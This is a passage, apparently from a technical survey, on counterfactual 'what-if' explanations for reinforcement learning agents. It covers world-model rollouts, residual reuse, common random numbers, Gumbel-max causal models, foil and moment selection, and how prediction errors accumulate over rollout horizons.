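*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that the problem is general. Ordinary records show the outcome of only one action for each event, so a world model trained on them cannot determine individual counterfactuals, however much data it has.

The central example is very simple. Let U be a random number, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Action a has the outcome Y(a) = U. For action a′ there are two possible worlds:

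Y(a′) = U, or Y(a′) = 1 − U.

In both worlds, either action gives outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the records look identical. Suppose the agent took a and the outcome was 0.9. Action a′ would also have given 0.9 in the first world, but 0.1 in the second. The average effect of switching actions is zero in both worlds, but the effect on each event is always zero in the first and ranges from −1 to 1 in the second.

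The paper also has a theorem against getting around this with a better generative model. Many generative models turn random noise into an outcome, and some can run backwards, from an outcome to the noise that would have produced it. One could use such a model to recover the noise behind the 0.9 and feed it back in with a′. Suppose, however, that the noise is relabelled for a′ only, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, 0.8 becomes 0.2, and so on. All noise values are still equally likely, so every prediction about a′ stays the same, but the answer to the counterfactual question flips. Even a perfect fit to the data gives no reason to prefer one labelling over the other.

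A definite answer from a world model to "Would it have slipped that day?" must therefore depend on an assumption or on additional information, and it is worth finding out which.

### Reusing the part that the model failed to predict

For many physical systems, *Counterfactual World Models* relies on the assumption that the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces. The resulting rule is called residual reuse:

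estimated z(t+1) under a′ = z(t+1) + m(z, a′) − m(z, a)

Here z is the encoded state before the action, z(t+1) is the encoded state that followed, and m is the world model's prediction. Suppose a boat sails through an unseen current. The model predicted that the boat would end up 10 metres to the east, but it ended up 13 metres away in that direction. For another heading, the model predicts 4 metres. The rule gives 13 + 4 − 10 = 7 metres. It adds the unexpected 3 metres to the prediction for the other heading, on the assumption that the current caused them and would have pushed the boat just as far on that heading.

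This is exact if the two effects add up. Otherwise it is an approximation that improves as the time step h gets shorter. In a short step, the boat's propulsion and the current each move it by an amount roughly proportional to h. Each affects the other only by moving the boat to a slightly different place, where the other force may be slightly different. This interaction is proportional to h². The paper proves that no method with the same information can improve at a faster rate across all systems of this kind.

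The rule needs quite a lot to be true:

- The recorded actions depended only on what the model can see, plus independent randomness. A skipper who felt the current and steered against it would violate this.
- The records cover the action in question.
- The disturbance adds its own force and doesn't scale the action.
- Nothing collides or reaches a mechanical limit during the step.
- The step is short compared with the time the two forces need to affect each other.
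- The encoded state contains whatever determines the response to the action, such as the boat's speed.
- The effects add up in the coordinates used. Positions usually work, but raw pixels don't.

The rule works very well when these conditions hold. The main tests used simulations of a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching arm and a container of liquid, with hidden disturbances that accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes. The ordinary world models explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, and the same models explained 86–96% with residual reuse. Even a predictor that knew the true simulator, but not the observed outcome, explained only about 50%. Shuffling the observed outcomes between events lowered the score to between −15% and 6%, so the improvement came from information about the particular event. An underwater vehicle was harder to predict,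 and the rule reached 71–74% with the standard amount of data and 90–94% with sixteen times as much.

Residual reuse can also make predictions worse. Suppose a worn motor delivers 80% of the commanded movement on a day when the model expects the average of 90%. A command of 10 moves the robot by 8 instead of the predicted 9. For a command of 2, the model predicts 1.8, so residual reuse gives 8 + 1.8 − 9 = 0.8. The true answer is 1.6, so the model's unadjusted prediction is closer. In the experiment with faults of this kind, correcting the encoded state lowered the score from 41–42% to 6–11%.

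The rule also does poorly when objects touch. In a task where a robot pushes a block, it scored between −44% and 6% on the block's velocities, even with exact predictions from the simulator. A negative score is worse than always guessing the average. Ignoring the outcome scored 20–39%. In raw pixels, the rule leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving it.

The rule's biggest limitation for what-if rollouts is that it covers only a single transition. It does not chain counterfactuals over many steps, so it can't produce a seven-step video. It also suits the robot's fall poorly, because the fall is a sudden event and not a small additional push. No one can confirm from the records alone that the rule is safe to use. Outcomes that vary more after larger commands suggest a scaling fault, but the absence of such warning signs doesn't prove that the effects add up.

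### Repeating the same chance events in a simulator

A simulator can run the fact and the foil under the same chance events. Giving both runs the same seed, the number that determines the sequence of random numbers, isn't enough to ensure this. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) explains that once one run uses a random number that the other doesn't, all later chance events can differ.

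*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives an example from epidemiology. A program goes through a list of people and uses a random number to decide whether each one is infected. If so, it uses another to draw an incubation time. Without a vaccine, person 1 is infected and uses the first two numbers, so person 2 gets the third. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program draws no incubation time for them, so person 2 gets the second number. Person 2 may therefore be infected in one run but not the other, although the model contains no link between the two people. A driving simulator could go wrong in the same way if the agent met an extra car in the foil and the simulator had to draw a random speed for it.

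This can be fixed by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2", so that the order of events doesn't affect which number each event gets. One can test for the problem by adding a placebo, a change that uses an extra random number but should not affect the outcome. If the outcome changes, the two runs are no longer aligned.

Someone still has to decide which events count as the same in both runs. Suppose a patient has an appointment with one health worker in the first run and with another in the second. The random draw that decides whether the patient catches an infection could be tied to the appointment, in which case both runs share it, or to the particular pair of people, in which case they don't. Buffalo and colleagues argue that nobody can automate this modelling choice. In the robot example, an engineer who gives "slip at step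 2" the same label in both corridors has assumed that the cleaner mops them on the same days.

None of this biases the interventional answer, since averages over many rollouts are correct even with misaligned seeds. Shared chance events still help, because when the totals of the fact and the foil rise and fall together, their difference varies less and can be estimated from fewer pairs.

World models can also reuse the same chance events in both trajectories. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes generating the fact in a video world model, storing all the random noise used, and generating the foil with the same noise. The noise doesn't have to be inferred from a recording, so the answer is exact, but only for episodes the model generated. The relabelling theorem still applies, so ordinary training does not determine whether the same noise represents the same physical event under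 both actions. Ma and colleagues suggest that training the model against pairs of futures from a simulator could establish this correspondence, but so far they have only illustrated the method in a small grid world.

### Assuming a causal model

Hospital records don't include a simulator or a random seed. For such cases, Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, assume a particular causal model, a rule that turns the state, the action and some random noise into the next state.

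They first show how much the what-if outcome depends on the rule. Suppose action a leads to states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and action a′ leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The agent took a and landed in state 2. One possible rule divides the line from 0 to 1 into a stretch for each state, with length equal to the state's probability, and draws a random number to pick the state. If the stretches follow the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under a′, this stretch belongs to state 3, so the agent would have landed there. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same stretch belongs to state 4 under a′, yet both rules fit any data equally well.

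State 3 is a strange answer, because switching to a′ makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2, the observed state, unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition called counterfactual stability. The outcome can change to another state only if the switch multiplies that state's probability by a larger factor than the observed state's. Here the factors are 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the agent would have landed in state 2 or state 4.

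Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It adds a random bonus, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each state's probability and picks the state with the highest sum. To answer a counterfactual question, one samples bonuses that agree with what happened, then picks again with the same bonuses and the probabilities for a′. In the example, the model picks state 2 again with probability 0.77 and state 4 with probability 0.23.

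Oberst and Sontag applied this to simulated patients with sepsis. They learned a treatment policy from 1,000 patient records that left out glucose levels and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods rated the policy above the simulated physicians', although it was much worse. To find out why, they generated five counterfactual trajectories for each patient and looked at the 10% of patients who had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived. For one of them, all five trajectories ended in a quick discharge because the policy stopped treatment. The patient's full record showed dangerously low glucose at the time. The trajectories were badly wrong about the patient, but they exposed the flaw in the policy. They also helped because they matched the record exactly until the treatments diverged, which a fresh simulation would not have done.

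One can calculate the range of answers from all the causal models that fit, instead of picking one model. For the robot that slipped in the short corridor, the probability that it would have slipped in the third is anywhere from 0 to 1. If it had not slipped, the range would be 0 to 0.25. If it had taken the long corridor, the answer for the short one would be exactly 0.2, because a safe arrival was certain and gives no information about that day's luck. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that such ranges are often too wide to be useful, especially over several steps, and narrows them by adding two assumptions, one of which is counterfactual stability. These assumptions don't narrow the robot's range, because they only constrain actions that can lead to the same states. If slipping in the third corridor is a separate state, Gumbel-max gives 0.2, the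 interventional answer.

Relying on Gumbel-max can lead to poor results when another causal model is true. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) looked for changes to an agent's past actions that would have led to a better result. They judged each solution by its expected total reward under the least favourable causal model that fits the data. In one grid world, their cautious method averaged 283, compared with 227 for Gumbel-max. On a frozen lake with slippery ice, it averaged 34.6, compared with −4.8 for Gumbel-max. Gumbel-max also often underestimated how many actions had to change. An explanation such as "one different move would have saved it" may therefore be true only under the chosen causal model.

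### Learning from pairs

Kim and colleagues build a world model that edits an observed trajectory in one of two ways. If a simulator is available, it can generate pairs of transitions with the same chance events but different actions, and the model learns to predict one transition from the other. These pairs contain the information that ordinary records lack, but the model learns the simulator's link between the two futures, which may differ from the real one.

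Kim and colleagues generate the alternative without pairs, using a diffusion world model, which produces the next image by gradually removing noise. They run the model backwards from the observed image to recover the noise, then forwards again with a different action. They tested this on the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, where the player jumps over cacti and avoids birds. The edited futures mostly kept the obstacles that had actually appeared, with a pixel error of 2.34, compared with 9.57 for futures generated from scratch. The game is a favourable case because it is obvious what should stay the same, since jumping has no effect on which cactus comes next.

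Kim and colleagues acknowledge that several causal models can fit the same environment. They prove that their training method remains unbiased whichever of these models they use, as long as the counterfactuals are exact. The choice of model can still affect explanations. Training averages over many events, and the models give the same averages, but they can give different answers to a question about one particular crash.

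### Matching the method to the question

| What someone generates | The question it answers | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One foil rollout in a simulator (COViz) | What could happen after the foil? | The simulator, and how much chance matters |
| Many foil rollouts in a simulator | What would happen after the foil, and how often? | The simulator |
| Many foil rollouts in the agent's world model | What does the model predict after the foil, and how often? | How well the model has learned the effects of the foil |
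| Paired runs with labelled random numbers | What would have happened in this simulated episode? | Which events the modeller treats as the same |
| Twin rollouts | What would have happened in this imagined episode? | What the model's noise stands for under each action |
| Residual reuse | What would have happened one step after this real event? | Whether the action and the disturbance add up |
| Gumbel-max trajectories | What would have happened in this recorded episode? | One causal model out of many that fit |
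| Edited trajectories (Kim and colleagues) | What would have happened in this observed episode? | The simulator that made the pairs, or the noise recovered from the model |

Unlike these methods, the reverse world model of Singh and colleagues generates a counterfactual state, one in which the agent would have chosen the foil. It starts from the state that the foil would have led to, predicts the code of the state before it, and decodes that code into an image.

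## Choose the alternative action and the moments to explain

Suppose the robot in the lobby can also wait for a step. Waiting reduces the return by 0.5 and leaves the long corridor open, so its action value is 6.0 − 0.5 = 5.5. The short corridor's is 4.2, so waiting is the second-best action. A method that uses the second-best action as the foil will produce a video of the robot pausing and then taking the long corridor. An onlooker who wanted to know what would happen in the short corridor won't find out from this video.

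| Foil | The question it answers | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's second-best action | What did the agent come closest to doing? | It may be a trivial variation on the chosen action |
| The agent's worst action | How much could a mistake cost here? | Almost any choice looks good beside it |
| An action the user names | Why didn't the agent do what I expected? | The user may have a whole plan in mind, and the agent may have little experience of it |
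| A whole policy | Why does the agent follow its strategy instead of this one? | Someone has to translate the strategy into a policy, and may get it wrong |
| Another agent's choice | How do these two agents differ? | The difference need not be either agent's reason for acting |

COViz uses the second-best action by default, because Amitai and colleagues assume that it is the most likely alternative and often the most informative for nonexperts. This default is reasonable for a car that has to overtake on one side or the other. It fails when the agent can postpone its best action or replace it with a near copy, such as steering one degree less to the left. COViz can also use the worst action or one the user selects. If someone has asked a question, the alternative should be the action they expected, with the agent's ranking used only when nobody has asked.

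### Why one forced step is often not enough

Suppose the onlooker does name the short corridor. With the one-way doors in place, forcing the first step is enough, since the robot can only go on. Without the doors, the robot can turn back after that step. Going on is then worth 4.7 on average and turning back is worth 6.0 − 0.5 = 5.5, so the policy turns back. In the what-if rollout, the robot enters the short corridor, steps back out and takes the long one, for a total of 5.0. No rollout shows the short route, however many the engineer draws.

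Action values have the same limitation, because Q(s, a) also assumes that the agent follows its policy after the first action. Without the doors, the action value of entering the short corridor is 5.0, the value of the detour, so comparing action values leaves out the short route's own value of 4.2.

Amitai and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried selecting states by the gap between action values. In those states, their simulated cars had a strong incentive to return to the original path after one forced action, so the two trajectories were almost identical. They note that this depends on the domain, since some environments don't let an agent return.

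They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. For the robot, two steps are enough. After the second, it has either slipped or got past the danger. If it has got past, continuing is worth 9.0, so the policy goes on to the charger on its own. Over many rollouts, the average total is now 4.2. Saulières describes a 2022 method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl in which the user proposes one or more actions in this way and the agent's policy then takes over. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an agent that controls the pumps of four connected water tanks. If a user asks what would happen with one pump at 2.5 volts, the system holds that voltage for 200 seconds, or ten of the agent's decisions, before returning control.

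The drawback of forcing several steps is that the agent no longer chooses the later ones. The one-step rollout shows that the robot would leave the short corridor if it found itself there. The two-step rollout shows what would happen if someone pushed the robot past the wet patch. Both can be accurate, but a viewer who confuses them will expect the robot to keep going if it enters the short corridor by accident. Forcing several steps can also take the agent into situations it never met in training, where its policy and world model may be unreliable.

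Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, offer a way to measure this cost, although they developed it to search for counterfactual states. In their example, an agent can collect a red key or a blue one and prefers the blue. An explanation in which it first collects the red key would misrepresent its behaviour. They therefore turn the action values at each step into probabilities, using the softmax function, and multiply the probabilities of the actions in the sequence. For the robot (leaving out the option of waiting), the two forced steps get

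e^5.0 / (e^5.0 + e^6.0) = 0.27 and e^4.7 / (e^4.7 + e^5.5) = 0.31,

so the sequence gets 0.08. These are scores and not real frequencies, because a robot that always takes the highest-valued action would never take either step. The first score is below one half for any foil that the agent values less than its own choice. The second is more useful to report, since it warns the viewer that the robot would probably not have continued.

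### Turning a question into a foil policy

People often have questions about a strategy, which may take many steps and depend on what happens along the way. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) turns such a question into a complete foil policy. In its example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up.

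The method adds a bonus to the agent's learned action values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the learned values, and Q_I is the bonus for doing what the user described. Here "right" earns a bonus until the agent is next to a wall, and "up" earns one after that. The foil policy picks actions from Q_f the same way the agent picks them from Q_t. With the one-way doors back in place, the robot would need a bonus of more than 6.0 − 4.2 = 1.8 to enter the short corridor.

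The reward behind the bonus shrinks with the distance d from the state the user asked about, in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²). At a distance of σ, 37% remains, and at 2σ only 2%. The foil policy therefore follows the user's suggestion at first and gradually returns to the agent's own behaviour. Another setting controls how rigidly it follows the suggestion. At one extreme, it takes the requested action in every nearby state. At the other, it may do something else if this creates more opportunities to take requested actions later.

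Van der Waa and colleagues prefer using a bonus to forcing the actions, because the simulated agent still chooses in its usual way and can depart from the request when the reward is high enough. But this means the foil policy may not do what the user asked about. If the bonus fades too quickly in the building without doors, the robot turns back and takes the detour again. Their formula for the size of the bonus also needs care, because it uses the difference in immediate reward between the requested action and the learned one. Every first step from the lobby has a reward of −0.5, so the difference is zero and the robot would get no bonus. It is safer to base the bonus on the difference between the two actions' values.

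The method finds the consequences by running both policies for a number of steps in a transition model. If an action's outcome is uncertain, the method can take the most probable next state each time, although this would never show the robot's slip. Van der Waa and colleagues also mention building a Markov chain, which keeps the probabilities of the outcomes.

Classifiers then translate the simulated states into concepts such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest", and the actions into outcomes such as reaching the goal or falling into a trap. The developer labels each outcome as good or bad. A sentence template turns the result into text.

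The contrastive version reports only differences, either just the consequences that occur under the agent's policy but not under the foil policy, or the differences in both directions. The robot reaches the charger by either corridor, so both lists omit the charger, as they should on Lipton's account. But the slip occurs only under the foil policy, so the one-directional list omits the robot's entire reason. Sets also don't record repetition, so if the classifiers describe every step as "in a corridor", the difference between four steps and eight is lost.

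Van der Waa and colleagues surveyed 82 people about example explanations for the grid. The explanations covered either the next action or the whole policy, and gave either contrasts or all the consequences. Participants picked the explanation in each pair that helped them more to understand the agent, then said which properties had influenced their choice. They favoured explanations that addressed the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The researchers warn that the best next action in this grid was usually obvious, so explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial. The survey also recorded only preferences and did not test what participants had understood.

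*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports that people often preferred complete explanations of a policy to contrastive ones, and that the complete ones were never worse when they were reasonably short. If the full consequences of both policies fit on a page, showing them all is probably better than showing only the differences.

Kim, Chen and colleagues accept vaguer requests. If a user wants more conservative control of the water tanks, their system smooths the agent's sequence of actions:

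new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

With α = 0.3, a jump from 2 volts to 4 becomes a step to 2.6, then to 3.02, and so on. A language model picks α from the user's wording. If the user proposes a different kind of controller, such as one that switches a pump between two settings, a language model writes the foil policy as code. The code may not match the user's request, so a second language model checks it.

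In one example, the water level in one tank briefly moves away from its target, and the alternative action is the opposite of what the agent did. This action reduces the deviation in that tank but increases it in another, and control gets worse overall. The example answers "why not?" well because it shows what the agent would have had to give up.

### Another agent's choice

A foil can also come from a second agent. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) presents DISAGREEMENTS, the method on which COViz builds. One agent, the Leader, acts in a simulator, and at every state the method checks what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do. When their choices differ, the Disagreer takes over for a fixed number of steps. The simulator then returns to the state where they disagreed, and the Leader continues. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come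 up.

Every step of the foil trajectory now comes from a real policy. If the Disagreer prefers the short corridor, it follows that corridor to the end without anyone forcing the later steps. But the comparison doesn't explain why the Leader rejected the Disagreer's action. It is most useful to someone choosing between agents. In a study with 74 participants, it helped people pick the better of two game-playing agents. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same procedure to gather data on two policies' preferences.

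To rank the disagreements, Amitai and Amir rescale each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1. They then add the two agents' values for the last state of each trajectory and compare the sums. A disagreement ranks highly when both agents assign a high value to one trajectory's last state and a low value to the other's.

This can miss disagreements about goals. Suppose each agent gives 0.9 to the state it reached and 0.1 to the state the other reached. The two agents' scores for each state add up to 1.0, so the disagreement gets an importance of zero. Agents with different reward functions can easily disagree like this, and someone choosing between them would surely want to know about it.

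### Which moments to show

If someone asks about a particular decision, that is the one to explain. Otherwise a selection rule has to pick a few moments from thousands. The best-known rule comes from HIGHLIGHTS, a method for summarizing an agent's behaviour in short clips. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its measure of a state's importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

This is the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* uses it to select 100 of 306 states from a simulated bike-sharing system. Other versions subtract a different value from the highest, either the second-highest, as Amitai and Amir do for their baseline, or the average, as in Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. In the robot's lobby, where the action values are 6.0, 5.5 and 4.2,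 the three versions give 1.8, 0.5 and 0.77. The choice of corridor looks much less important under the second-highest rule only because the robot can also wait.

All these gaps depend on the agent's own estimates. A car that hasn't learned to stop at red lights may give similar values to braking and driving on, so no red light will appear among its important moments. Huang and colleagues call this a false negative. To test its effect on viewers, they left one situation, the ball arriving from above, out of a set of clips from the video game Pong. Viewers trusted this agent about as much as one shown with a complete set, though they had a weak tendency to take control from it more often.

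An action-value gap can also be large when little is at stake. Amitai and Amir describe two driving agents that each consider the other's way of overtaking a bad mistake, then end up in the same place a few steps later. They therefore compare the ends of the two trajectories, and COViz does the same for a single agent:

I(s) = |V(state k steps after the fact) − V(state k steps after the foil)|

This measure filters out forced steps that the agent quickly undoes, but it leaves out the rewards collected along the way. After eight steps, both of the robot's trips are over and no reward remains, so the formula gives 0 for a decision worth 1.8 on average. Adding the rewards from the k steps to each side would fix this.

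Taking the absolute value also hides which trajectory did better. After two steps, a robot that hasn't slipped in the short corridor is in a state worth 9.0, and a robot in the long corridor is in a state worth 7.0. The importance is 2.0, and it would still be 2.0 if the two values were swapped.

Sampling moments at random from the agent's runs shows typical behaviour, since frequent situations come up more often, but many of these moments are uninformative. When Amitai and colleagues used randomly sampled moments, people shown only COViz or only a breakdown of the expected rewards did worse than a coin toss on the less informative ones.

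Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, score whole trajectories. They multiply the gap between the best and worst action in each state by a measure of closeness to the goal, then average over the trajectory:

I(trajectory) = average of [max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)] × |V(s) / V(final state)|

The trajectories came from throughout an agent's training, so its performance varied. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five trajectories that scored highest on this measure had an average reward of 207. The five chosen only for having the largest gaps averaged 117, and all ran out of time. The measure is good at finding successful runs, which is useful for showing what an agent can do but risky for judging whether it chooses well.

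### How selection can flatter an agent

Clifford F and colleagues keep the trajectory with the best outcome among the highest-scoring ones. At each state along it, they forbid the original action, force another and let the policy continue. Every alternative earned less reward in LunarLander and took longer in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm. They conclude that the agent's path was "robustly superior". When they selected a trajectory by the gap alone, some alternatives did better than the original, which they regard as a confusing or incorrect explanation.

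This approach is backwards for someone who has to judge the agent. The researchers chose the trajectory for its good outcome, so changing it unsurprisingly made things worse. A developer would want to see the alternatives that did better, because they are evidence of the agent's mistakes.

Suppose a badly trained robot always takes the short corridor, and four trips in five end with a total of 8. An engineer picks the trip with the best outcome, generates a what-if rollout for the long corridor, and gets 6.0. The robot looks optimal because the only alternative ends worse, but the short corridor is worth only 4.2 on average. Clifford F and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation. The runs of a fully trained agent are nearly identical in quality, so ranking them offers less insight.

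Scoring foils with the agent's own values can also make the agent look better than it is. An agent that picks the action with the highest value will, by definition, give every foil a lower or equal value, even if its values are badly wrong. So no foil will look better than the chosen action, whichever moment is selected. Rewards counted in an accurate simulator don't have this problem.

A poor selection of moments also distorts people's judgement of an agent. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sequeira and Gervasio showed people clips of three agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. They measured the mismatch between how much help viewers thought each agent needed and how often it actually lost a life, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For the best agent, the mismatch was 0.31 when the clips showed only high points,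 0.40 when they showed only low points, and 0.04 when they showed a mixture of common and rare situations. But for an agent that had learned an extreme fear of water, the mismatch was at least 0.98 under every selection rule.

The selected clips can also mislead viewers by chance. One of Amitai and Amir's driving agents had learned to keep its distance from the car in front, but the clips happened to show it driving fast in an empty lane, which made it look less careful than it was.

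A fairer display would add randomly chosen moments to the important ones and include some in which the alternative did better. It should also show how often that happened across all the decisions tested, for example "the alternative did better in 31 of 306 cases", so that viewers can tell how typical the selected moments are.

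## Choose how far ahead to look and what to show

After picking a decision and a foil, the user still has to choose when to stop the rollouts. For the robot, the stopping point can change which corridor appears better. The table gives the average reward the robot has collected in each corridor after a given number of steps.

| Steps shown | Long corridor | Short corridor | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
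| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Neither |
| 2 | −1.0 | −3.0 | Long |
| 3 | −1.5 | −3.4 | Long |
| 4 | −2.0 | 4.2 | Short |
| 7 | −3.5 | 4.2 | Short |
| 8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | Long |

The slip happens at step 2, and the robot reaches the charger at step 4 in the short corridor or step 8 in the long one. If the trajectories are cut off anywhere from step 4 to step 7, the short corridor looks much better only because the robot in the long one hasn't reached the charger yet. Adding the value of the last state to each total gives 6.0 and 4.2 at every horizon, provided the values are correct, but a single number then again represents everything after the cutoff.

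A horizon can also be too long. If the robot spends the rest of the day making deliveries, a rollout of 500 steps mostly shows deliveries, and the choice of corridor explains little of what the viewer sees. Amitai and colleagues stop COViz after seven steps because, in their highway simulator, fewer steps gave the difference too little time to appear and more steps gave later states too much influence. Seven steps suits that simulator but would be one of the worst choices for the robot.

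### How errors build up

A world model is also more likely to make an error in a longer rollout. Suppose it predicts the position of an important object correctly with probability 0.97 at each step. If errors are independent, the probability that every prediction is correct is 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74 over 10 steps and 0.97³⁰ = 0.40 over 30 steps. A comparison needs two correct rollouts, which lowers these probabilities to 0.54 and 0.16.

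Errors are seldom independent. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which trains a world model to control small drones, explains that each prediction becomes the input for the next. After one error, the model is predicting from the wrong state, so another error is more likely. Errors also repeat across rollouts. A model that has missed the wet patch will miss it in all 100 imagined trips, and sampling more won't help. The same model may be right for hundreds of steps in a dry, empty corridor.

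Models also differ in how their errors grow. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), one model's error started low but then grew exponentially. The error of three others changed much less with the horizon, possibly because they gradually lost information about the starting point and predicted what usually happens. That would be bad for a what-if comparison, since rollouts that began with different actions would look alike once information about those actions was lost.

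Only some of this damage is visible. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed 100 recorded robot actions through several world models. An older type began to drift at step 50, and by step 100 its images were so corrupted in all three of the long tasks shown that a viewer would easily notice. But *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) argues, from driving and trajectory-prediction benchmarks, that long rollouts tend to keep plausible motion while losing the effects of mass, friction and contact. A model with this fault could show the robot moving smoothly over the wet patch.

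Better training reduces these problems, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that no current remedy eliminates them.

### When to stop

If the task has a goal, the rollout can stop there, as in Wenninghoff's prototype. It should also stop at a failure such as the slip. Each trajectory should run to its own end, even if one takes four steps and the other eight. Rollouts still need a maximum length, because early in training the prototype may not find a workable path to the goal.

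If the task has no goal, one can stop when the choice of action no longer matters, that is, when the values of the latest states of the two trajectories have stayed close together for several steps. The rewards collected by then account for nearly all of the difference between the actions. However, this rule relies on the agent's own value estimates, which may be wrong.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, give a bound that doesn't depend on those estimates. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the value left out after H steps is at most

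γᴴ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.95 and seven steps, the bound is 14.0 out of a possible 20. Reducing it to 1% of the maximum takes 90 steps, or 1,533 steps with Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997. The bound assumes that every later reward is the maximum possible, so it usually requires far more steps than an explanation needs. It gives no limit for the robot, which doesn't discount.

The remaining option is to end the trajectory when the model's predictions become too uncertain. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, train 100 versions of a world model and measure how much the versions' predictions disagree. A rollout ends once the disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the training data. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of these rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps,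 depending on the task, although the usual advice is to keep rollouts short. Stricter limits on disagreement made the resulting agents much worse. Shorter rollouts depended more on the value estimate at the end, and those estimates became far too high. This is a reason for caution when a designer ends an explanation early and uses a value estimate for the remaining steps.

Checking the uncertainty of each step separately can miss a gradual build-up. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore set separate limits for the uncertainty of a single step and the total along the path. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model Training* (2026) bases its limit on the model's typical uncertainty a chosen number of steps ahead, and always allows at least four steps. A guaranteed minimum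 makes sense in training, but in an explanation it could show people steps for which the model's predictions are already uncertain.

These rules will usually end the foil's rollout first, because the agent has less experience of it. If the robot has never entered the short corridor, the what-if rollout may stop just inside the door. The video should then end with a note that the model can't predict any further, and nobody should compare the two totals. Versions of the model can also agree on a wrong prediction because they learned from the same data, so the effects of untried actions need a separate audit.

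### What imagined frames look like

The most direct way to show the imagined states is to decode them into images, like the small, blurred ones from Wenninghoff's prototype. The imagined world does not persist when the agent circles back, and Wenninghoff considers this a major weakness for mazes and route planning, where the agent has to know where it is.

*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) decoded rollouts from DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. The agent collects food from two patches that darken as the food runs out, and the imagined frames reproduced both the darkening and the layout of the patches. The rollouts ran for 50 steps, although the agent had learned from rollouts of only 15. The later frames may still be good forecasts, but they extend further ahead than any rollout that shaped the policy.

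By 2025, the images had improved greatly. Dreamer 4 generates 640-by-360 frames, with 56 times as many pixels as Wenninghoff's. Hafner and colleagues had a person play Minecraft inside the world model. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best of the earlier models tested. In Oasis, placing a few blocks could make large structures appear that the player had never built. A what-if rollout with this fault would show effects that its actions didn't cause. After Hafner and colleagues trained the model on robot videos, people could also steer an imagined robot to flip a bowl or move a towel.

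Consistency over time has improved less. Dreamer 4 stays consistent only over the last 9.6 seconds, compared with at most 1.6 seconds for the earlier models, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. Sharper frames also remove a useful warning, because blur shows the viewer that the prediction is uncertain. A sharp image of a dry floor looks equally convincing whether or not the floor is actually dry.

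Frames contain more detail than any other display, but a single video gives no probabilities or rewards, and the viewer has to work out which differences matter.

### Events and their timing

Describing a rollout as a list of events, as van der Waa and colleagues do, removes most of that work, but it also leaves out anything the developer has no label for. If there is no label for "wet floor", for example, the robot will seem to slip for no reason.

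Ruggeri and colleagues add probabilities and times by estimating, for each action, the chance of an event at each future step. For the short corridor, their method would give a 0.2 chance of a slip at step 2 and a 0.8 chance of reaching the charger at step 4. It learns these estimates from experience, without sampling rollouts. It learns the estimate for four steps ahead from the next state's estimate for three steps ahead, so errors in the three-step estimate can still carry over. The estimates also don't show how events are connected, such as whether the robot ever slips and still reaches the charger.

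The same approach can show when rewards arrive. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) describe a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The action values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Broken down by step, they are:

- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
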